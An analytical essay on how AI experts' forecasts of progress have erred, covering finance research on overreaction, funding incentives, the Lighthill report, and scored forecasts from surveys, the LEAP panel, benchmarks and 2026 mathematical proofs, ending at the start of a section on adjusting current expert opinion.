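To forecast a date, an expert has to estimate how much work remains and how fast the field will do it. The easiest guide to speed is the last few years. Suppose 60 units of work remain and the field's long-run speed is two units a year, so the right forecast is 30 years. An expert who has just seen a boom at three units a year may say 20 years, and one who has just seen a slump at 1.5 units may say 40. If the speed then returns to two units, both forecasts will be off by ten years.

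Some AI forecasters have assumed that recent progress would continue. Nick Bostrom's 2014 estimate that a champion Go program was about a decade away assumed that programs would keep gaining one amateur grade a year. But nobody has followed AI experts through a whole cycle, so the best measurements of this kind of reasoning come from finance.

*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six surveys of what people expected from the American stock market between 1963 and 2011. The respondents included individual investors, chief financial officers and the writers of more than 120 market newsletters. They were generally more hopeful after prices had risen. In the Gallup survey of individual investors, the expected return for the next year peaked at about 14% in January 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom, and fell to about 4% in February 2009, near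 the bottom of the financial crisis. A 20% rise in share prices over the past year added about 1.8 percentage points to the expected return. On average across the surveys, returns from a year earlier had a tenth of the influence of returns in the latest quarter.

These expectations were poor forecasts. For each extra percentage point that Gallup's investors expected, the market's return over the following year was about two points lower. That estimate is imprecise, and on its own it can't rule out that the expectations had no predictive value. But if investors had been right on average, returns would have been one point higher for each extra point they expected, and Greenwood and Shleifer (2013), in a draft of the same paper, rejected that hypothesis with a p-value of 0.04. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) point out that influential rational models imply that investors expect lower returns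 in good times, whereas investors in surveys expect higher ones.

Stock returns are a poor model for technical milestones, however. Optimistic investors buy shares, which raises the price and makes the high returns they expect less likely. Greenwood and Shleifer suggest that this may be why investors forecast returns badly, while surveys about inflation or employment growth can be quite accurate. Optimism about AI, by contrast, brings in money and staff, which could make a milestone arrive sooner. Investors also find out within a year whether they were right, while someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades for a single answer.

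Company earnings are a closer comparison, since an analyst's optimism does not directly reduce a company's profits. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) sorted companies into ten groups each December from 1981 to 2015 by analysts' forecasts of their earnings growth over the next three to five years. Analysts expected earnings to grow 38% a year in the top group and 4% in the bottom. Over the previous three years, earnings per share had risen by 56% in the top group and fallen by 8% in the bottom.

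Growth in the top group then slowed, and analysts cut their forecasts. The top group's shares returned 3% over the following year, compared with 15% for the bottom group. Upward revisions tended to come before disappointments, which corresponds to a negative b in the regression of errors on revisions. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that analysts react to news about twice as strongly as they should. If an AI expert did the same, each new date would miss the truth by roughly as much as the old one, but in the opposite direction.

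The analysts' forecasts had what Bordalo and colleagues call a "kernel of truth". The top group did contain more of the rare companies that go on to grow like Google, but analysts overestimated how many. An expert who brings a predicted date forward after a breakthrough may likewise be right to move it but move it too far.

These results compare companies with one another, while AI's cycle concerns a whole field over time. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024) also found overreaction in the market as a whole, using an index of expected long-term growth for S&P 500 companies, but the forecasts covered only the next few years. The 2019 study found some underreaction at short horizons, so the size of the effect depends on the horizon, and nobody has measured it at 20 or 30 years.

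The same study suggests how to recognise overreaction among AI experts. Analysts' forecasts for the top group drifted back down even without bad news. If AI experts overreact, those who changed their predicted dates most after a striking result should move them partly back during a period with little news.

### Different people answering

The average forecast can also move because different people are giving forecasts. In a boom, the field hires people attracted by the excitement. In a slump, some of them leave, and others keep doing the same work under another name.

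A field's membership can change very quickly. SIGART, the American computing society's AI group, almost tripled in size between 1973 and 1978, so even if nobody left, nearly two thirds of its 1978 members had joined in the previous five years. Who counts as a member also depends on what researchers call their work. In the 1990s, a survey of self-described AI researchers would have missed many of those working on neural networks, who were the most hopeful about that method.

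There is less evidence that newcomers are more optimistic than researchers already in the field. The best hint is that Drew McDermott saw unease among longer-serving researchers in 1984, which suggests that newer arrivals were less worried.

The finance surveys can't fully separate the effect of people changing their minds from the effect of different people responding. Gallup surveyed different investors each time, the University of Michigan surveyed no consumer more than twice, and the set of newsletters changed over time. But changes in who responded probably don't explain most of the pattern. Chief financial officers of large companies mostly keep their jobs whether or not shares have been rising, and the correlation between their expectations and those of Gallup's investors was 0.77.

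A little algebra shows what a *panel*, a survey that returns to the same people, can add. Let S₀ and S₁ be the average dates that people present in both surveys gave in the earlier and later one. Let N be the newcomers' average date and e their share of the later group, and let L be the average date of those who left and x their share of the earlier group. Then:

change in the average date = (S₁ − S₀) + e(N − S₁) − x(L − S₀)

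A field's average forecast can change because its members change their minds or because people join or leave. Suppose a field doubles in size and nobody leaves. The established researchers still say 2060, but the newcomers say 2040, so the average moves from 2060 to 2050. Suppose instead that everyone, old and new, projects recent progress forward and says 2050. The average again moves by ten years. Two separate surveys would show the same change in the average in both cases. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, would show that the established researchers kept their forecast in the first case and moved it by ten years in the second.

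For the panel to work in a slump, researchers have to keep surveying members who have left AI or renamed their work. Otherwise, the average can shift again without anyone changing their mind. The panel alone can't show whether a change of mind was justified, because people who overreact and people who learn properly both revise their predicted dates.

### Promising what sponsors want to hear

Researchers may also make public forecasts that they don't fully believe. A group that promises results in five years has an advantage with sponsors over one that promises them in thirty. Its rivals then have a reason to match the promise, and published forecasts become more hopeful than private ones.

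AI was unusually exposed to this pressure. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the field depended on government agencies because early work was concentrated in a few laboratories, the computers were expensive, and, above all, AI lacked commercial products that might have attracted other sponsors. The field's health therefore depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near.

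Sociologists have studied such promises in many technologies. In the 1990s the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once sponsors and competitors accept that a technology is coming, researchers have to work towards it or appear to be falling behind. In their 2006 review of this research, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues treat expectations as "performative", meaning that expectations help to shape the future they describe, for example by attracting money and coordinating people's work. This explains why a public forecast can be useful to the person making it even if it is wrong, but not whether that person believed it.

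ARPA's history fits the incentive explanation less well than one might expect. During the 1960s boom, the agency demanded no specific results and had close ties to its favoured laboratories. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT, sent it a great deal of money and later rejoined its faculty. Haigh quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, as writing that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". A sponsor this friendly had little need for researchers to promise results by a set date.

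The pressure to promise concrete results grew in the 1970s, when the agency was less generous. Patrick Winston of MIT remembered that researchers exaggerated more when money was scarce. If that was typical, incentives would make public forecasts *more* optimistic in slumps, contrary to the usual story. Booms also encourage exaggeration, because start-ups need investors and new programmes need approval. Incentives therefore explain why public forecasts were too optimistic in general better than they explain why optimism rose and fell.

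Comparing what the same researcher writes in a grant proposal and in an anonymous survey would isolate the effect of incentives. If incentives drive the cycle, the gap between the two should widen and narrow while the anonymous answers stay steady. Public statements and surveys are known to differ by roughly a decade, but this is weaker evidence because it compares different people, and optimists may be more willing to publish.

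### Promises that change the outcome

So far the forecasts have had no effect on when the milestone arrives. But suppose a goal needs 600 researcher-years of work and the field has 20 researchers, so it would take 30 years. Someone promises it in 15 years, and sponsors believe the promise and pay for 40 researchers. The goal then arrives after 15 years.

Now suppose the sponsors lose patience after five years and pay for only ten researchers from then on. The field has already done 200 researcher-years of work, and the remaining 400 take another 40 years. The field reaches the goal after 45 years, and the same promise has a horizon ratio of 3 solely because the sponsors cut funding.

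Parts of this loop are visible in finance. NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations* reports that investors put money into share funds when they expect high returns. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, in *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, found that when analysts are optimistic about long-term earnings, investment booms in the near term, and disappointing earnings and a contraction follow one to two years later. This resembles an AI summer and winter, but is much faster, and the correlation doesn't prove that optimism caused the boom.

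In the expert-systems boom, funding also followed promises and was later cut, partly because of events outside the field. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that the Reagan administration's budget cuts contributed to DARPA's reduced support for AI.

The example also assumes that progress is proportional to staff, which may be far from true. The AGI-09 participants evidently thought the assumption was wrong, since a hypothetical windfall for the field changed their estimated dates by only a few years. If they were right, money has too little effect on distant milestones for the feedback between funding and expectations to change their timing much. The feedback would matter more for products that are a few years away.

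### What the Lighthill episode shows about the loop

The Lighthill report looks like a clear case of a missed promise that led to a funding cut. On this reading, researchers had promised too much, an eminent outsider noticed, and Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh lost the support of the Science Research Council.

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's and Michie's papers and concluded that the council had given the apparently independent report a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further, saying that the council wanted grounds for taking money away from Michie. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) accepts that Lighthill received a strong steer and adds that the council was concerned about costs. The official purpose was more neutral. John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* explains that Brian Flowers, who headed the council, wanted help deciding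 on requests for AI funding. There is good evidence for a steer, but that doesn't establish that the council had already decided to take money away from Michie, so Haigh's version may be too strong.

Lighthill formed his own judgment rather than simply writing what the council wanted. He worked on the report for 39 days and listed about 50 people whose views or work he had drawn on, including McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Michie himself. Agar traces Lighthill's main criticism to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Someone with that view would probably have opposed a general science of machine intelligence even if its researchers had promised very little.

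Edinburgh also had local quarrels. The sociologist James Fleck, quoted by Agar, wrote that the AI group's publicity and focus on research attracted hostility from departments with heavy teaching loads. Lighthill gave a self-serving account of the outcome in 1982, when he told the research council's new head that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with the main work proceeding well while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

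The Lighthill episode is weak evidence that missed promises trigger cuts. Disappointing results probably made the report easier to accept, but costs, personalities and Lighthill's own idea of good science also mattered. The episode is better evidence that a funder that already has doubts can look for an expert opinion to support them, so Lighthill's pessimism should not count as an independent sign of what experts believed in 1973.

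Lighthill's report also failed to convince the researchers it criticised. McCarthy wrote that if one took Lighthill's division of the subject seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". Michie was still complaining in 1980 that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. Losing funding angered them, but there is no sign that it lowered their expectations of AI.

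One of Lighthill's supporters, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, did change course. He had basically agreed with the report in 1973, but in October 1982 he and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's AI staff and facilities. Japan's Fifth Generation project had by then alarmed Western governments, so Needham may have followed the mood. But expert systems had also begun to work in industry, which was a good reason to think better of the field.

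### When results move both money and beliefs

Needham's case illustrates the most innocent explanation. When a program publicly succeeds or fails, researchers change their forecasts and sponsors change their budgets, so the two move together even if neither influences the other.

The history of computing supports this, because other fields had similar incentives but different fortunes. Military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research money in the 1950s, and sellers of all kinds of computers made futuristic promises. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that early predictions about graphics, databases and scientific computing were also too optimistic, but that these fields eventually met and surpassed those predictions. AI, by contrast, did not deliver on Herbert Simon's central promises.

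His comparison of expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables, is even closer. Both began as bold ideas of disputed practicality, produced impressive prototypes, won Turing Awards and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Database companies such as Oracle became some of the most successful in the world, while expert-system companies failed because most of their customers struggled to learn the skills to use the software. What customers learned from using the products can explain this difference, but hype can't, because both technologies were hyped.

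Funding has often followed results. Investment in deep learning surged after AlexNet's success, and American funding for machine translation dried up after a decade of poor results.

Budget changes that had nothing to do with AI, such as the Mansfield amendment and the Reagan-era cuts, would provide a cleaner test. If researchers revise their forecasts based only on results, such a cut should delay their predicted dates for AI by no more than the lost staff and computers justify. A larger delay would mean that their optimism also depended on the funding itself. But no poll asked researchers for their predicted dates both before and after either event.

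People can respond to real results and still overreact, as the analysts whom Bordalo and colleagues studied did. To tell whether people reacted by the right amount, we have to look at their later errors, which their forecast revisions should not predict if they learn correctly. Even this test can mislead, because forecasters who don't yet know how a process works can reason well and still make predictable errors for decades.

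### Where the bias would be

The five explanations can produce the same rise in published optimism during a boom, but they put the mistake in different places.

| Explanation | One person's private forecast in a boom | Where the bias is |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting recent progress | Moves earlier by too much | In each person's forecast |
| Changing membership | Stays the same | In the average, unless the newcomers know better |
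| Incentives to promise | Stays the same | In public statements only |
| Promises that change the outcome | Moves earlier because money has arrived | In forecasts that assume the money will last |
| Justified learning | Moves earlier by the right amount | Nowhere, on average |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A breakthrough may justify an earlier date, lead people to move their forecasts too far, and attract newcomers who are even more optimistic. The average forecast would then be too early for two reasons, and a panel that surveys the same people over time could remove only the newcomers' effect.

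The loop between promises and money creates a bias that is easy to overlook, because the forecaster may be right about the technology. In the example with 600 researcher-years of work, the wait was 15 years if sponsors stayed and 45 if they left, or 30 on average if both were equally likely. A forecaster who said 15 would have estimated the work and the current speed perfectly, and erred only in assuming that the boom budget would last.

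## In which direction have experts erred since 2012?

Since 2012, forecasters have mostly been too late in predicting what AI systems can do in tests and in mathematics, and too early in predicting when machines would take over driving and other work. In the first boom, by contrast, nearly all the errors in the scored forecasts from 1954 to 1973 came from predicting progress too early. Recent forecasters have made many more predictions with a clear outcome than their predecessors did, often for one to five years ahead, and a good number have come due. Funding has lasted so far in this boom, so nobody knows how its forecasters will behave in a slump.

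### Three surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. All of them had recently published in leading AI venues, and most of the questions repeated a 2016 survey. Some respondents, picked at random, estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated the same for every *occupation*.

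| Event | Chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task | 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation | 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, investment climbed and language models became fluent, yet the 50% date for every task moved only one year earlier and the other three dates moved later. The large shift came in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rising investment alone evidently did not make researchers more hopeful. A product they could try themselves, or the public excitement about it, may have done so, but the surveys can't separate the two.

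Forecasts for narrower tasks moved in the opposite direction over the longer period. Respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. They also gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

These shifts don't prove that the 2016 respondents were too hopeful. The surveys asked how many years it would be until machines could do each task, and kept every task on the list even if machines could arguably do it already. So someone who answered "one year" in each survey would give a later date every time.

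*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, pointed out that milestones due within a decade would show how reliable the experts were. That decade is now over. The respondents gave even odds that a machine could write a good high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots could do so by about 2023, three years earlier. Their date for automating truck driving, 2027, has not yet arrived.

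### Why similar questions give dates decades apart

The 50% dates for tasks and occupations in 2023 were 69 years apart, which is puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply would leave few occupations for people, if any. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but their questions about tasks and occupations differed in two ways that may have contributed to it.

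First, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Second, people who answered the question about occupations had just estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, and had named a job they thought would be among the last. They probably still had that job in mind when they estimated when all jobs would be automated.

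The averaging method can turn a modest difference in opinion into a large difference in dates. The surveyors fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If 30% of respondents think an event will practically never happen, the other 70% must give it an average probability of 71% before the whole group's average reaches 50%. That may take decades longer than it takes the 70% to reach an average of 50%.

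The forecasts also depended on how respondents were asked to answer. Half gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which put the 50% point 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is therefore a blend of roughly 2040 and 2057.

The results of the two questions are much closer on how far opinion moved. From 2022 to 2023 the horizon fell from 142 years to 93 for every occupation and from 38 to 24 for every task, both reductions of a little over a third. Respondents seem to have become more optimistic by about the same proportion on both questions.

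If machines can do everything by 2047, the researchers' answer to one question will have been exactly right and their answer to the other 69 years too late, so any judgment of their optimism depends on which question is used.

### Forecasts of test scores

Most of the forecasts that can now be checked concern benchmarks, standard sets of problems used to compare AI systems. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to forecast scores on two of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's model Minerva reached 50.3% that month.

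Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for 2023. The result on MATH was slightly lower than he expected, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, was slightly higher than he expected, at the 66th percentile. One big surprise was enough for him to correct his expectations, but other forecasters' predictions were again too low.

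The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate, and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They exchanged arguments and had an incentive to be accurate. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they assigned to the results AI systems went on to reach:

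| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and people without specialist knowledge underestimated it more. Improvements in the same language models produced all four results, so the results are not independent evidence.

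Domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million, so the participants were not cautious about technology in general. Across the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus that covered more kinds of progress. Forecasters competed for prize money on 111 questions about events from six months to more than six years ahead. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and found no overall bias, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in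 the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain this.

Prieto doubts that all of these measures are very informative about AI. The questions on computing power, for example, covered the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also concerned dates before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

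By the start of 2025, some forecasters had largely stopped underestimating progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, scored a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of that year. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. These views are common among people concerned with AI safety. The date from the general survey of researchers was much later, 2047.

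The last column of the table shows the actual rise divided by the rise the median respondent forecast. The starting values include the results of o3, a strong OpenAI model announced around the time of the survey.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise as share of forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
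| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The benchmark forecasts were close on average, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates, but the revenue forecast was much too low. This was partly because the survey gave OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, and by the end of that year the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied their expected growth to that newer figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly two fifths of the shortfall. The rest is because revenue grew faster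 than even these enthusiasts expected.

However, experts overestimated how much public attention to AI would grow. Some expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political concern within the year, but public attention barely rose.

Being right about benchmarks does not show that these forecasters are right about 2030. In the survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk.

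### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to track beliefs about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects through monthly surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its experts are a broader group than the AI researchers in the older surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The rest were economists and staff of policy institutes.

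Several of the panel's capability forecasts looked too cautious almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of 15 hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But that score meant solving only five problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

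In the eighth wave, from April to May 2026, the panel forecast a measure from the evaluation group METR. The measure is the length of software tasks, in hours of work by a human expert, that a model completes with 80% reliability. The best model scored 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four fifths of the expected rise had already occurred.

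The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. The increases from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and from 3.4 to 8 hours are both about 2.3-fold, but the experts' median answers imply that the first would take eight months and the second several years. Extending the trend would have given a much earlier date than 2030, though the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

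The median date of 2050 for AGI also comes from the eighth wave. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The date is for when the panel agrees that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

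When asked again about AI's importance by 2040, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39, almost twice as much as experts did. Expert opinion gathered around a high but not extreme level, as the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

The panel's most widely reported number caused a dispute. The Institute first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI could write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* repeated this as 23% odds. But the survey had asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario best matched what had happened.

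An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 23%, and so does an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Their answers are identical, even though the first expert sees almost no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance. After readers pointed this out, the Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

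Later waves have not produced new dates for AGI. Respondents in the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that two days after the wave closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

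### Mathematics

The largest errors about capabilities concern mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI could routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals within 22 years. They gave 27 years, or 2050, for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, without further human help. That was three years later than their date for AI outperforming people at every task, so they evidently saw such a proof as one of the last things AI would achieve.

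It took three years. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof settles a Millennium problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits it to an internal AI system, and the company also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), as many as 10,000 copies of the system worked at once for about 88 hours. OpenAI had tried the system on all six remaining Millennium problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

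On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and was the best-known open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs.

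Few people expected this, even in the months before. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In LEAP's thirteenth wave, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

A year earlier, LEAP's experts had considered a weaker condition, that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one. According to Aigazine, they gave it a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Metaculus users were less surprised. On isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%.

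Scoring still depends on each question's wording. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the 2023 question well, because people chose the problem and supplied the computers, while the system found the proof. The Riemann proof fits LEAP's question better, because a person contributed as much as a co-author would, without being named as one. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which has a median forecast of December 2035, remains open until a peer-reviewed journal publishes a proof that an AI system found independently.

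These errors are weaker evidence about human-level AI than their size suggests. Researchers misjudged the order of events as well as their timing, and a system that excels at mathematics may be unremarkable at other tasks. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits a system that can make thousands of attempts, because only one has to succeed and a computer can identify the one that does.

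### Where forecasts ran ahead of events

Driving is different because a car has to succeed every time. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years after his deadline.

Forecasts about the scale of the self-driving business were less accurate. In 2016 John Zimmer, then president of the taxi-app company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020. Neither had happened by late 2026.

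In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panellist compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects the technology to spread almost everywhere eventually, but companies have to satisfy regulators city by city.

Geoffrey Hinton made a partly similar mistake about radiologists. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when he spoke. That year Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

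His remark made a forecast about image analysis and gave advice that assumed another forecast, about employment. Programs match specialists on some kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, speak to patients and carry out procedures, so a program that reads scans better does not automatically replace them.

Executives' predictions of when general AI will arrive are harder to score. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Almost four months after that date, the best model could not reliably finish software tasks that took an expert two hours, so his forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading.

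Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026. He gave 2026 as the earliest date, not his best guess, so the year ending without such AI would not by itself prove him wrong. Anthropic made a firmer forecast in March 2025, telling the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The year's mathematical proofs make that forecast seem far less extravagant than it did, but mathematics is only one of the fields Amodei listed.

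The table uses the same scoring as for the earlier booms.

| Forecast | Made | Date forecast | Outcome used | Error in years | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: driverless cars for ordinary people | 2012 | 2017 | 2020, Phoenix | +3 | 1.6 |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides driverless | 2016 | 2021 | Not by late 2026 | At least +5 | At least 2.0 |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Not by late 2026 | At least +6 | At least 7.0 |
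| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | 2024 | 2025 | Not by early 2026 | At least +1 | At least 2.0 |
| 2016 survey: good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | 2023, chatbots | −3 | 0.7 |
| 2023 survey: long-standing mathematical problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026, Navier–Stokes | −24 | 0.11 |

The positive and negative errors in the table differ in source as well as subject. The positive errors come from individuals, most of whom ran companies that needed investors or customers, and people remember their statements because they proved wrong. The negative errors come from surveys that reported every answer. A 2016 survey about the share of taxi rides that would be driverless in 2021 might have shown a much smaller error than Zimmer's.

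Forecasts of AI's economic effects have not been clearly too high or too low. In the expert-systems boom, sales fell short of analysts' forecasts, but in 2025 the revenue of three leading AI companies was 190% of the median forecast in the survey that Epoch AI scored. Revenue, however, measures only what customers pay, not how much they benefit.

Forecasts for the whole economy cannot be scored yet. In LEAP's tenth wave, described in the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected annual growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades.

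### Did forecasters revise far enough?

There are too few matched forecasts to estimate b, the coefficient on revisions. In some cases, though, forecasters raised their expectations and were still too cautious, which suggests underreaction.

Minerva's score on MATH in June 2022 was four times what forecasters had predicted. Participants in the persuasion tournament, which ran over the following months, had good reason to raise their expectations, but their forecasts were still too low. The superforecasters in LEAP's thirteenth wave knew that one Millennium problem had just been solved, yet gave only a 10% chance to what happened next. That single event is weak evidence that their forecast was too low, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

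Other forecasters' errors showed no such pattern. Steinhardt's errors for 2023 were small and in both directions, as were most of the benchmark errors in the survey for 2025. People who followed the tests closely seem to have stopped underestimating scores, at least in forecasts made a year ahead.

A test based on revisions can miss news that forecasters ignored altogether, as the survey forecasts for mathematics show. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward their forecast of when AI could do every task by 13 years, but their typical estimate of the time until AI could prove publishable theorems hardly changed. A large error that follows almost no revision adds to a, the constant bias, but provides little information about b.

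The outcome of the most important revisions is not yet known. These include the move from 2060 to 2047 and a change in the Metaculus community's median date for general AI, which Grace and colleagues note fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Those forecasters will have moved too little if such a system arrives in 2028 and too far if it arrives in 2036. Researchers may also have overreacted to the disappointments with self-driving cars by giving later dates for automating truck drivers.

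All these revisions come from one boom, when most news about capabilities was good. Experts who were slow to believe good news might be just as slow to believe bad news, or they might push their dates back by decades after the first poor year.

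## How should a reader adjust current expert opinion?

Readers of AI forecasts in late 2026 will encounter two opposite pieces of advice. One is to move predicted dates later because experts have always oversold AI, and the other is to move them earlier because recent progress has been faster than experts expected. Both assume that past forecasts erred mostly in one direction, that those forecasts resemble the one being corrected, and that today's forecasters have not already allowed for the error.

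### The case for later dates

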